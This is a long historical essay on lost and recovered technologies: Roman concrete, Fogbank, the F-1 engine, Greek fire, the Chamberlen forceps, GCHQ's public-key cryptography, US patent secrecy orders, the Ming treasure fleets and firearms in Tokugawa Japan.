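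Roman builders knew what the ash did but were wrong about why. In *The Ten Books on Architecture, 2.5*, written in the first century BC, Vitruvius told them to burn white stone, slake the lime, and mix it with three parts of pit sand or two of river or sea sand. He said that adding a third part of crushed burnt brick would improve mortar made with river or sea sand. He explained the setting of lime by the four elements, believing that the kiln burned the moisture and air out of the stone and left its pores open, so that it mixed readily with sand. He knew that limestone loses about a third of its weight in the kiln, but he thought the loss was water boiling off, when it is really carbon dioxide.

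*The Ten Books on Architecture, 2.6* is devoted to the ash, a powder from around Baiae and Vesuvius that lets builders set piers in the sea. Vitruvius reasoned that fires beneath the mountains had dried out the ash as a kiln dries out limestone, so that both absorbed water quickly and stuck together. This didn't explain why Tuscany had hot springs but no such powder, so he proposed that the fire there had passed through a different kind of rock and left a coarse sand.

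A builder with this theory could only have tested an unfamiliar ash by trying it. Romans still managed well enough by shipping ash from the Bay of Naples to distant harbours, finding similar deposits in the Greek islands, and using crushed pottery where there was no ash. Fired clay is a pozzolan, so Vitruvius's advice to use crushed brick was good regardless of why he thought it worked.

#### The white lumps

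The more recent dispute concerns how Romans added the lime. Roman mortar is full of white lime lumps, from specks to gravel-sized pieces, and scholars had mostly taken them for signs of careless work, such as poor mixing or badly burnt limestone. *Hot mixing* (Seymour, Maragh and colleagues, 2023), from Admir Masic's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports on ten fragments from the city wall of Privernum, south-east of Rome. The researchers mapped the chemical elements in and around the lumps and identified the forms of calcium carbonate inside. Some of these forms arise where there is little water, so finding them would be odd if the lime had soaked in a pit for weeks.

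They concluded that the builders had put quicklime straight into the mortar, alone or with slaked lime, a method called hot mixing. Quicklime heats the mortar by 55 to 60°C as it takes up water, with hot spots above 200°C. The surface of each lump of lime reacts with the ash to form a rim, protecting a porous core rich in calcium. When a crack opens in the wall, it tends to run through these weak lumps. Rainwater seeps in, dissolves some of the calcium and deposits it as calcite, which fills the crack.

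To test this, the group made cylinders of modern mortar, some with quicklime. They split each cylinder, fixed the halves half a millimetre apart and ran water through the gap for up to thirty days. Ordinary concrete can close cracks of about 0.2 millimetres by itself, so they chose a wider gap. At first, 10 to 30 litres an hour flowed through the cracks. In the samples with quicklime, the flow fell almost to nothing within one to three weeks as calcite filled the gap, while water still ran through the control.

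The experiment shows that lumps of lime can seal a crack. It is weaker evidence about Roman walls, because the test mortar contained Portland cement, the standard modern binder, and its lumps were fresh. Old lumps have largely turned into calcium carbonate, which dissolves less readily than slaked lime. Seymour and colleagues accept that this hinders healing, but argue that the lumps have enough internal surface to still supply calcium.

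Hot mixing also seems to contradict Vitruvius, who said to slake the lime before mixing the mortar. The 2023 paper suggests that his choice of words may resolve the conflict. He calls the lime for plaster *macerata* ("soaked") and the lime for structural mortar *extincta* ("extinguished"). Translators have generally taken both to mean slaked, but the second could describe quicklime that takes up its water in the mortar itself. One word is weak evidence for this, and the group's critics could also say that the city wall of Privernum might not be typical.

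A building site in Pompeii, abandoned when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, provided better evidence. *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology* (MIT News, December 2025) reports that Masic and his collaborators sampled a half-built wall, finished walls, repairs and the heaps of material the workmen had left. In one heap they found pieces of quicklime already mixed dry with volcanic ash. They used isotopes to distinguish lime that had reacted in this way from lime slaked beforehand. The workmen had evidently ground the quicklime, stirred it into the ash and added water last.

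Masic now guesses that readers have misunderstood Vitruvius, who also wrote that suddenly soaking the warm, dry, burnt materials produces an effervescence of "the heat latent in the bodies of them all". This sounds like hot mixing, but it comes from his theory of why ash and lime cohere, while his plain instruction about slaking is in the chapter on making mortar. Perhaps he described one good practice and builders used several. Live Science points out that Pliny the Elder, another Roman author, clearly described quicklime reacting with water, and that nobody yet knows how common hot mixing was.

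Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing in a piece of concrete from a second-century latrine at Hadrian's Villa, outside Rome, although it contained similar lumps with similar rims. They preferred to explain the lumps by uneven burning, incomplete slaking and centuries of slow reaction with carbon dioxide. In their sample, the calcite from that reaction had become the main binder and had filled small cracks as it grew. Since every lump had turned to calcite, they could not tell whether it had started as quicklime or slaked lime. The latrine is therefore limited evidence against hot mixing, but lumps alone cannot prove hot mixing either. The dry heap at Pompeii is much stronger evidence because the reaction there had barely begun.

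If Roman builders did mix their mortar hot, they may have liked the method because the mortar set faster. They could not have chosen it for repairing cracks over many centuries, since none of them lived to see that. A builder who switched to slaked lime would have noticed slower setting, but neither he nor his grandson would have noticed any loss of durability. Steps like this are especially easy to lose because their benefits take longer than a lifetime to appear.

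#### Whether anyone forgot

Ryan (2020), in *Did the late Romans just forget how to make concrete?!*, argues that people stopped putting up buildings like the Pantheon because they lost the funding, not the knowledge. In his account, Romans first used concrete as a cheap filling for thick walls. The great vaults and domes came later, from the reign of Nero onwards, because emperors paid for them, and they were concentrated in Rome because emperors seldom paid for buildings elsewhere. When that funding ended, concrete went back to being a filling. As evidence that the knowledge outlived the western empire, Ryan, a historian, cites the sixth-century writer Procopius, who described the emperor Justinian using concrete that set under water for a new harbour at Constantinople. Wars and poverty in the east then ended most monumental building for centuries.

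Ryan's claim that building techniques never die is too sweeping, and one harbour does not show that a mason in ninth-century France could have built another. But the evidence from mortar also suggests decline without a sharp break. *The San Saturnino Basilica (Cagliari, Italy)*, a study of mortars in Sardinia from Roman times to the Middle Ages, reports that the manufacturing technique apparently changed little, but the raw materials got worse after the empire fell. Masons far from a volcano had always had to get ash shipped in or use crushed pottery instead. Byzantine builders went on using crushed pottery for centuries, and the Dutch later made waterproof mortar for their sea defences with a volcanic rock called tarras.

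In Ritchie's terms, Roman concrete went into weak decline almost everywhere, and into strong decline where skilled crews dispersed and supplies of ash stopped. Only the Roman practice of hot mixing seems to have been lost entirely, and scholars still disagree about how much difference it made.

Engineers restored large-scale building in waterproof concrete using a different method from the Romans'. *Historic Concrete Science* (Elsen, Jackson and Ruiz-Agudo, 2022) traces this to the English engineer John Smeaton, who in 1756 was looking for a mortar for the offshore Eddystone lighthouse. He found that impure limestone worked best, contrary to Vitruvius's advice to use white stone. Dissolving such limestone in nitric acid left a residue of quartz and clay, and he concluded that this was what made the lime set under water. In 1796 James Parker patented a cement made by burning nodules of clay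 and carbonate, and called it "Roman cement". No Roman had made cement like this, although its promoters claimed to have recovered an ancient secret.

Then chemists worked out which ingredients mattered. In 1813 the French engineer Collet-Descotils identified silica as the important one, and in 1818 Louis Vicat proposed an index for predicting how well a lime would set under water:

hydraulicity index = (silica + alumina) ÷ lime

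Vicat's index wrongly gave silica and alumina equal weight. A century later, Edwin Eckel's version weighted silica about two and a half times as heavily as alumina and also included iron and magnesium. But even with Vicat's cruder index, an engineer at a new quarry could analyse the stone and predict roughly how it would behave. No Roman recipe made this possible, so a Roman builder had to know that the good powder came from Baiae.

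Modern concrete is a functional replacement for Roman concrete. It is not obvious that the modern product is worse. Most ordinary Roman buildings have gone, so people compare the best survivors, such as the Pantheon, with average modern work. Zhu and colleagues add that the main threat to today's concrete is the rusting of the steel inside it, which Roman concrete did not have. Maas seems right to classify Roman concrete both as a technology that people lost and found again and as one they may still not fully understand but have since equalled.

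### Fogbank

Modern factories keep far better records than Roman builders did, but those records can still omit the step that matters. Maas finds that recent losses tend to involve technologies that were secret, designed by trial and error, or dependent on custom parts and unwritten skill, especially once production had stopped for some time. Fogbank, a material whose composition and purpose are still classified, had several of these features. The US government made it for the W76, a submarine-launched missile warhead, until 1989 and then closed the plant.

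When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank. According to a March 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of how its predecessors made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the work had retired or left. NNSA had considered a substitute but was confident it could make Fogbank again because the government had done so before. The GAO found that problems with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year and cost nearly $70 million to fix.

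The shortage of records and staff was only part of the trouble. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, published a short public account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The new plant had followed the old process closely, yet some of what it made was not good enough. Investigators eventually found that the finished material depended on an impurity in one of the starting materials, which the old factory's cleaning process had left in and the modern process removed. The original workers had not known this, so they could not have passed it on.

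A more faithful copy of the old plant, including its impurities, would have worked better than an improved one. Chemical analysis restored the ability, together with a government willing to keep paying until the work succeeded. The agency delivered refurbished warheads for the next decade and completed the programme in 2018. Its engineers also ended up knowing more about the material than the people who first made it, because they now knew the impurity had to be there.

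Secrecy made the loss more likely, because few people had worked on Fogbank and outsiders could not study it. But secrecy cannot explain the loss of the impurity, since nobody knew that it mattered.

### The Saturn V's engine

The F-1 engine had a much better paper record. Five of these engines lifted the Saturn V, and each produced about 680 tonnes of thrust. *WIRED*, which Maas quotes, reports that every design document from the Apollo programme is still on file, and calls the popular story that NASA threw away the blueprints an urban legend. However, the documents are not enough to build an engine from.

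Part of the reason is that the drawings show what the designers intended, but the workers who built each engine by hand made small adjustments that nobody added to the drawings, so every F-1 had its own quirks. Knowledge of these adjustments was relational tacit knowledge. Industry had changed too. The aerospace historian Scott Lowther, also quoted in *Technically Lost*, points out that the Saturn V used many off-the-shelf parts that no shop has sold for decades.

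The designers did not fully understand why some of the design worked. Early F-1 engines suffered from combustion instability, in which the burning inside the chamber starts to pulse and can destroy the engine in a fraction of a second. The engineers had no theory good enough to predict it. They changed the pattern of holes and metal dividers on the plate that sprayed in the fuel, ran the engine, and set off a small bomb in the chamber to see whether the burning would steady again. After about 2,000 full-scale tests, they had a plate that passed. Its drawing gives the position of every hole but doesn't show which positions matter, so anyone who alters the plate to suit modern tools risks bringing back the instability.

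NASA returned to the F-1 engine in 2012 and 2013, when it was considering a modern version for a new rocket's boosters. A team of young engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took apart surviving engines and 3D-scanned them. They used the scans to make tools for the fasteners, including an adapter for one turbopump bolt that no existing tool could remove. In January 2013 they fired the gas generator, the small burner that drives the pump.

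Maas overstates this as having to re-engineer almost the whole engine. The team learned how the old engine worked and ran one part of it, but nobody has built a complete new F-1. NASA kept the solid-fuel boosters it already had, and its new rocket, which first flew in November 2022, has more thrust at liftoff than the Saturn V did. Nobody therefore knows how long it would take to make another F-1. The attempt would start from a better position than the effort to remake Fogbank did, because museums and NASA stores still hold engines that engineers can take apart and measure.

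## Secrets that lasted, leaked or died with their keepers

Few people knew how to make Fogbank because the work was secret. Anyone who keeps a secret runs a similar risk of losing the knowledge. Telling fewer people and making fewer copies lowers the chance of a leak, but it also leaves fewer people to pass the knowledge on and fewer documents that might survive a fire.

Some invented figures show how the two risks pull against each other. Suppose that in each generation every keeper has a 5 per cent chance of giving the secret away and a 20 per cent chance of dying without a trained successor. The keepers can also divide the secret into parts, so that a spy needs all of them, though so do the owners. If n people know each of k parts, then:

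chance of a full leak = (1 − 0.95^n)^k

chance of loss = 1 − (1 − 0.2^n)^k

| Who knows what | Full leak | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person knows everything | 5% | 20% |
| Twenty people each know everything | 64% | almost nil |
| Four people each know a different quarter | almost nil | 59% |
| Twenty people, five to each quarter | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Dividing the secret among twenty people is safer on both counts than trusting one person with all of it. But the formulas hold only if the keepers' misfortunes are independent, and an army that sacks the city may kill all twenty in a week. A rival who gets three parts may work out the fourth. An outsider may make the same discovery without a leak.

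### Greek fire

Greek fire, as Crusaders named it, was a burning liquid that Byzantine warships sprayed at other ships through a metal tube, or *siphōn*, on the bow. It stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, dates its use at sea from about 673 to at least the 1180s. The weapon helped defeat Arab sieges of Constantinople in the 670s and in 717–718, and later burned the fleets of rebels and raiders from Rus'.

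The main source for the origin of Greek fire is Theophanes, a monk who wrote more than a century afterwards. He credits the invention to Kallinikos, an architect who had fled to the Byzantines from Syria. But he also mentions ships fitted with siphōns a year or two before Kallinikos's fire destroyed an Arab fleet, so Kallinikos may only have improved an existing weapon. Armies in the region had been throwing burning petroleum long before that, but spraying it was new.

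The historian Alex Roland explains in *Secrecy, technology, and war* (2017, first published in 1992) how the Byzantines kept Greek fire to themselves. In a passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Technologies that we've lost*, he describes the weapon as a system of ship, tube, cauldron and liquid, and argues that a thief would have needed all four. Shipwrights built the vessels in Constantinople and other ports. Smiths fitted the cauldrons elsewhere in the same yards, and the bronze workers who made the tubes were probably a separate group. None of them dealt with the chemists who made the liquid in the capital's main arsenal. The crews who operated the weapon at sea may never have met any of these workers, so a captured sailor could reveal only a small part of the secret.

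This resembles the last row of the table, with several people holding each part. But Roland writes "most probably" and "it is possible" at important points, and some of his account is a reasonable guess about how the shipyards worked. His account doesn't establish that an emperor designed the arrangement for secrecy, since large shipyards divide their labour anyway.

The emperors also imposed a religious ban. The tenth-century emperor Constantine VII wrote a manual of statecraft that included an answer for foreigners who asked for the fire. The answer was that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor, on condition that only Christians made it and only in their capital. The manual adds that a governor once took a bribe to betray the secret, and that fire from heaven consumed him as he entered a church. If the story has any basis, at least one keeper had revealed the secret or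 handed over some of the liquid.

#### What the captors lacked

Between 812 and 814 the Bulgars took 36 siphōns and a supply of Greek fire, and in 827 the Arabs captured a fireship intact. No source reports that either then used the weapon as the Byzantines did.

Roland's explanation is that the Bulgars and Arabs had the hardware but not the people who understood it. The Bulgars are a poor test of this, because they fought on land without a war fleet to carry siphōns and could not have replaced the liquid once it ran out. The Arabs are a better test, because they had ships, petroleum and, by the ninth century, special troops who threw burning oil from small copper vessels. Even with a captured ship to study, they kept using pots and catapults. They seem to have lacked the skill to build and work the siphōn more than they lacked a formula, although modern writers have focused mostly on the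 formula.

Perhaps they also saw little reason to copy it. The siphōn had a short range and was safe only in a calm sea with a favourable wind. Muslim captains learned to keep their distance and protect their ships with hides soaked in vinegar.

The historian John Haldon (2006), in *'Greek fire' revisited*, reports wide agreement that Greek fire was a liquid petroleum weapon, unrelated to gunpowder or other explosives. He also discusses a rival theory by Th. Korres, who agrees that it was petroleum but thinks catapults threw it in containers. Byzantine authors do describe thrown pots, but they also describe tubes, and the princess Anna Komnene wrote that Byzantine ships in 1099 shot fire through the mouths of gilded metal lions.

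Haldon and Maurice Byrne proposed a design for the apparatus in 1977, and in 2002 Haldon led a team that built one at full size for a television programme. The team had to change the layout because even modern welders could not make the original version safe under pressure. The rebuilt machine threw flame up to about 15 metres using simple materials that the Byzantines also had, so the chroniclers' descriptions are believable. But no Byzantine source records complaints about this danger, which suggests that the Byzantine makers had solved the problem in some other way. Haldon's machine does the same job, but nobody can check how closely it matches theirs.

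#### Forgotten or out of supplies

Mentions of Greek fire become rare in the twelfth century. When the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203, the defenders sent burning ships against the Venetian fleet, but no account of the siege clearly mentions Greek fire. Charles suggests that the Byzantines may have forgotten the secret or lost access to the right crude oil. His opening remark that the recipe died with the empire in 1453 is hard to reconcile with the near absence of mentions for more than two centuries before then.

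Gizmodo favours the explanation that the secret of Greek fire was forgotten. By tradition, only the imperial family and a family called Lampros knew all of it, and Byzantine emperors often died violently. If each emperor was supposed to tell the next, a few coups could have stopped the secret from being passed on. But modern scholars find the Lampros story implausible, and it conflicts with Roland's account, which Gizmodo quotes with approval. If chemists in the arsenal made Greek fire for a whole fleet, they would still have known how to make it after an emperor was murdered.

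A shortage of oil and ships explains the silence more easily. Haldon's team chose a light crude oil from between the Black Sea and the Caspian, where the shrinking empire had less and less reach. Its navy had also collapsed by 1203. The chronicler Niketas Choniates accused the admiral, Michael Stryphnos, of selling the fleet's anchors and sails for his own profit. A government with hardly any seaworthy warships would not have paid men to practise with siphōns.

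The sources cannot settle the dispute, and the two explanations may describe successive stages of one decline. The fleet may have decayed first, after which the smiths and crews trained no successors because there was no work for them, until nobody knew how. Secrecy would have mattered most at the end, because the Byzantines had kept the knowledge from their neighbours and so could not relearn it from them, as the Inughuit relearned kayak building from neighbours who still practised it.

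### The Chamberlen forceps

Greek fire was hard to copy even for someone who had captured it, but the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and midwives in London, had a secret that anyone could have understood at a glance. It was the obstetric forceps, a pair of curved metal blades. The operator slides them one at a time around the baby's head, joins the handles and pulls. Without forceps, a surgeon usually killed a baby that was firmly stuck and removed it with hooks to try to save the mother.

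Peter Chamberlen the Elder probably invented the family's obstetric forceps around 1600, and four generations used them. Seeing the forceps would have revealed how they worked, so the Chamberlens kept them hidden. According to later stories, they brought the forceps in a gilded box that took two people to carry, sent the relatives out of the room and blindfolded the mother.

The Chamberlens were open about having a secret, because it brought in patients. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen the Elder went to Paris to sell it. The leading French obstetrician, François Mauriceau, tested him on a woman whose pelvis was so deformed that she could not give birth. Chamberlen worked on her for three hours behind a closed door and failed, and she died soon afterwards. He went home without a sale and translated Mauriceau's textbook into English. In the preface he wrote that his family could deliver babies without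 hooks where others needed them. He apologised for not explaining how, saying that his father and brothers made their living by it.

Chamberlen later apparently sold something to the Dutch surgeon Roger van Roonhuysen, whose circle resold it to other practitioners who promised to keep it secret. Two doctors bought the secret and published it in 1753, revealing a single lever. Either Chamberlen had sold only half of his invention or the Dutch had been guarding a different tool.

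The secret came out as the family line was ending. Hugh Chamberlen the Younger died in 1728 without a son, and by then other English practitioners had forceps, perhaps because he had become careless or generous. Edmund Chapman described the instrument in print in 1733. Jean Palfyn, a surgeon from Ghent, had shown his own forceps to the Academy of Sciences in Paris around 1720. Unlike the Chamberlens' forceps, his had blades that did not lock together, which suggests he worked out the idea himself.

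Nobody can say how many people died because the Chamberlens kept their forceps secret for over a century. Few mothers had a Chamberlen attend them, so in principle the instrument could have helped many more. Earlier disclosure would not have brought all of that benefit, since forceps used unskillfully can injure both mother and child, and surgeons would have needed time to learn. The effect of secrecy on the instrument itself is easier to see. Within about twenty years of Chapman's book, André Levret in Paris and William Smellie in London had given the blades a second curve, which the Chamberlens' own forceps lack, to fit the mother's pelvis.

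Those forceps turned up in 1813 under the floor of a house in Essex where the family had lived. Even if the Chamberlens had told nobody and Palfyn had never tried, a surgeon who saw the contents of the box would probably have guessed what they were for. A simple tool can preserve a secret after everyone who knew it has died, but a barrel of Greek fire could not.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, either by courier or in person. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, began to wonder whether the shared key was necessary. He had read a wartime American report about a telephone scheme in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the speaker needs no secret. In January 1970 Ellis showed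 that something similar was possible for written messages, but he had no practical way of doing it.

For more than three years, nobody at GCHQ found one. Then in November 1973 a colleague mentioned the problem to Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, and he solved it in an evening. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. The receiver chooses primes p and q and publishes only their product, n. A sender who wants to transmit the number m raises it to the power n, divides by n, and sends the remainder:

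c = m^n mod n

The receiver then needs a number d for which n × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the lowest common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. To recover m, the receiver raises c to the power d and again takes the remainder after dividing by n.

With p = 5 and q = 7, n = 35. To send the number 2, the sender divides 2^35 by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The receiver knows the primes, so he can calculate that the lowest common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, or 4 and 6, is 12. He then finds that d = 11, because 35 × 11 = 385, which is one more than a multiple of 12. Dividing 18^11 by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number. An eavesdropper knows 35 and 18 but needs the two primes to find d. Factoring 35 is easy, so a real system uses primes with hundreds of digits.

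In January 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

The agency told its American counterpart and almost nobody else. In California, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with essentially the same key exchange that Williamson had devised less than three years earlier. Ralph Merkle had been pursuing a similar idea independently. In 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks's discovery, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's version is a special case.

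GCHQ gained little from its lead. The methods were slow and expensive on the computers of the time, and the agency did not put them to any important use before the public had them too. It then kept secret for another twenty years that it had discovered them first. Cocks described the work publicly in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Bostrom's claim that people will repeat a lost or hidden discovery fits this case very well. The number theory was old and public, computers were getting cheaper, and anyone who thought about electronic mail could see that it needed a way to share keys without couriers. Secrecy may have slowed GCHQ. The agency took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, mostly because the problem had not reached the right person. Diffie and Hellman published the same problem in a journal, and the MIT group solved it within months.

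### Secrecy orders on inventions

American officials tried to restrain open work on cryptography. In 1978 the US patent office placed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months, after he protested publicly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Commissioner for Patents must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the office does not publish the application or grant the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

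*Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, reports that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal year 2025. The total was 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to patent office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders in 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before. The Navy sponsored 168 of them and the Air Force 113.

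These numbers are small compared with the total number of patent applications. The US patent office told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2 per cent on the previous year (USPTO, 2026). The new orders of 2024 therefore amounted to roughly one for every 1,300 applications. Many of them also impose much less than total secrecy. In 2024, 145 were of the export-control type, which mainly aims to keep technical data from going abroad.

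The Federation of American Scientists (2016) found that most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government involvement, so the government is mostly restraining its own contractors and laboratories. Orders imposed on private inventors are called "John Doe" orders. There were 43 of these among the 85 new orders in 2018, none in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls them constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens from speaking. It also points out that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot judge what kinds of invention it withholds.

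The US government rarely rescinds a secrecy order. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024 it rescinded 81, out of about 6,000 in force. But an order can stay in force long after foreign engineers have published the same idea, just as GCHQ's papers stayed classified while students were learning RSA. The number of orders is therefore weak evidence of how much the rest of the world has yet to discover, though it does show how much the US government restricts.

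A secrecy order avoids one of the risks the Byzantines took, because the patent office keeps the application on file. The written description should survive, but the inventor may die before anyone can read it openly, and anything he left out would then be lost.

### What secrecy achieved

The Byzantines had sole use of Greek fire for about five centuries, and then everyone lost it, partly because no outsider had learned to make it. The Chamberlens kept their forceps to themselves for more than a hundred years, which delayed everyone else's use of them. GCHQ gained no useful monopoly and caused little delay, because the researchers in California and at MIT worked at their own pace, unaware that they were behind.

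Knowing that an invention works seems to have helped imitators less in these cases than it did with the atomic bomb. Arab sailors had watched Greek fire burn their ships, and Hugh Chamberlen had told Mauriceau's readers that babies could be delivered without hooks, yet nobody copied either invention for decades or centuries. Diffie and Hellman had no such hint and needed only a few years, though they were lucky that the mathematics was already in textbooks and the machines were arriving. Secrecy can probably hold for longer when outsiders lack a related skill, such as building a siphōn. That can't be the whole explanation, because any competent smith of 1600 could have made a pair of forceps. These cases also include only secrets that somebody eventually noticed, so they may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

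## Technologies that states and societies gave up

The Byzantine fleet may have fallen apart before anyone forgot how to make Greek fire, and equipment often disappears before knowledge when a technology is abandoned. Once a government cuts funding or forbids the work, training stops. Ships and machines last a while longer, then rot or rust without maintenance. Writing usually outlasts both because a book needs almost no upkeep, and people abroad may continue the craft.

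How long the skill survives depends mostly on the ages of the people who have it. If a shipyard stops training people when its workers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, half of them will have retired twenty years later, and after forty years nobody will be left. For much of that time, the owners lack only the will to build ships and could start again if they were willing to pay for it. Later, they would have to relearn the skill from drawings or from foreign shipbuilders.

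A renewed attempt can show whether people lost the knowledge of how to make something or only the will to make it. If they succeed soon after the money or permission returns, they had probably lost only the will. By that test, Fogbank was lost knowledge, since funding alone was not enough to reproduce it at first. Where nobody has tried again, historians have to judge from what survives.

### The Ming treasure fleets

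In July 1405 the Chinese admiral Zheng He, a eunuch who had served the Yongle Emperor since boyhood, left Nanjing with 255 ships and about 27,800 men. This was the first of seven expeditions that the court sent out up to 1433. The first three went as far as Calicut in south-west India, the fourth reached Hormuz on the Persian Gulf, and later ones visited Arabia and East Africa. The fleets displayed Chinese power and brought back envoys with tribute. Education About Asia reports that most historians reject a rumour that Yongle was looking for the nephew whose throne he had seized, because such a search would hardly have needed seven expensive voyages.

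The voyages depended heavily on Yongle's enthusiasm. He was also building a new capital at Beijing and fighting in Mongolia and Vietnam, and his finance minister, Xia Yuanji, opposed the voyages. In 1421 Yongle imprisoned Xia for objecting to another Mongolian campaign. When Yongle died in 1424, his successor released Xia and halted the voyages. He put the admiral in charge of the Nanjing garrison, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Zheng He*. The next emperor sent out one more fleet, which came home in 1433, but no later emperor paid for another.

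Civil officials disliked the voyages throughout, partly because court eunuchs ran them. Court historians dismissed them as ruinously expensive, according to Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China’s Greatest Explorer*. The government also had less need for big seagoing ships. Its most dangerous enemies were the Mongols to the north, and from 1415 barges on the rebuilt Grand Canal carried the grain that had previously gone to Beijing by sea.

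The ban on seafaring that writers often blame was older than Zheng He's voyages. The first Ming emperor outlawed private overseas trade in 1371, when pirates and rebels were troubling the coast, and allowed only the trade that came with tribute missions. Private merchants who went abroad were already breaking the law when Zheng He sailed, and many went on breaking it after 1433. Under a regulation of 1500, people who built oversized ships with two or more masts and took forbidden goods abroad in them could be put to death. Officials could not enforce the ban, and smuggling and piracy became so bad in the mid-sixteenth century that from 1567 the court let licensed merchants sail from Yuegang, a port in Fujian province, to most countries except Japan.

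By the 1590s officials were licensing about a hundred ships a year. Fujian could hardly have produced such a fleet if its people had forgotten how to build and sail seagoing junks, so smugglers must have kept practising these skills. Chinese ships went on trading in South-East Asia until the nineteenth century, according to *Zheng He*, another encyclopedia article on the admiral.

#### The missing records

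In a popular story, Ming officials destroyed the records of the voyages so that nobody could repeat them. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *The China That Europeans Discovered* repeats the claim of systematic destruction, while New World Encyclopedia blames an emperor and mentions only the last two voyages. Liu Daxia, an official in the Ministry of War, is usually blamed. In this story, a eunuch got the emperor interested in the voyages in the 1470s, and a clerk searched the ministry for the old files but couldn't find them because Liu had hidden them. Liu then told the minister that the voyages had wasted a fortune and thousands of lives, and that the files should be destroyed even if they still existed.

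This version comes from a book on foreign countries that Yan Congjian finished in 1574, about a century after the supposed event. In it, Liu hides the papers but does not burn them. Gu Qiyuan, in a collection of anecdotes published in about 1617, has him burn them. The official Ming history, completed in 1739, has a similar story in which Liu hides files about an earlier war in Vietnam to stop a eunuch from starting another. Both incidents may have happened, or one story may have grown out of the other. The article *Zheng He* favours a more ordinary explanation, that the papers were scattered among several departments.

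Even if Liu did burn some files, that can't be why the voyages ended, because they had already been over for about forty years. By then hardly anyone who had built the fleet would still have been working. A good deal of explicit knowledge also survived. Three men who had sailed with Zheng He wrote accounts of the countries they saw. A military encyclopedia of the 1620s contains a long chart of the route from Nanjing to East Africa, with compass bearings and the heights of guiding stars. In 1431 Zheng He had a summary of the voyages carved in stone. The summary, translated in Oregon State University's *Inscriptions of Zheng He, 1431*, includes the sixth voyage, one of the two whose records an emperor supposedly destroyed.

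#### How big the ships were

Whether any shipbuilding knowledge disappeared depends partly on the size of the largest vessels. The official Ming history gives their size as 44 by 18 *zhang*, or roughly 137 by 56 metres. No wooden ship of that size is known to have sailed anywhere else. Despite its iron bracing, the hull of the American schooner *Wyoming*, launched in 1909 and about 100 metres long, flexed so much in heavy seas that the crew had to keep pumping out water.

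The history's figures were also recorded late, after they had appeared in a fantastical novel of 1597. Some copies of an account by Ma Huan, who sailed with the fleet, also contain them, but scholars disagree about whether he wrote that passage. Believers in the giant ships cite a rudder post about 11 metres long that workers found at the Nanjing shipyard in 1957, but a rudder's length depends on the type of ship as well as its size.

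Better evidence came from the tomb of Hong Bao, another eunuch who commanded ships on the voyages. His epitaph, discovered in 2010, mentions a ship of 5,000 *liao*, a unit of capacity. Modern estimates put the length of such a ship at about 70 metres. That agrees with the upper limit in Sixth Tone, which says a ship of that length would be three times as long as Columbus's ships.

It seems much more likely that the largest treasure ships were about 70 metres long than that the giants existed. If so, Chinese shipwrights lost mainly the experience of building on that scale. If the giants did exist, the shipwrights also lost the solution to a problem that their successors could not solve. Either way, the state did not keep the details of the ships. Li Zhaoxiang's 1553 treatise on the Nanjing shipyard describes many kinds of vessel but gives no dimensions for the treasure ships.

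Ming China therefore lost the will to send fleets overseas first and some specialised knowledge later, while ordinary seafaring survived outside the government. For a long time the decision did its rulers little harm, because no other navy was strong enough to threaten them. The Portuguese took Malacca, a Chinese tributary, in 1511, nearly eighty years after the last fleet came home. But when they tried to force their way into southern China in 1521 and 1522, Ming coastal fleets beat them.

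### Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese then gave up guns for more than two hundred years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews welcomed the book as evidence that people can reverse technological change. Perrin hoped so too, and in a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, he offers Japan as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons.

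Japanese historians have rejected this account, as has the American historian David Howell in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009). Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) brings together the Japanese historians' archival findings. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. But the order's second article mentioned only swords, and officials mostly used the order to stop villagers from carrying swords, since a sword marked its wearer as a warrior. Villagers kept guns to shoot boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops.

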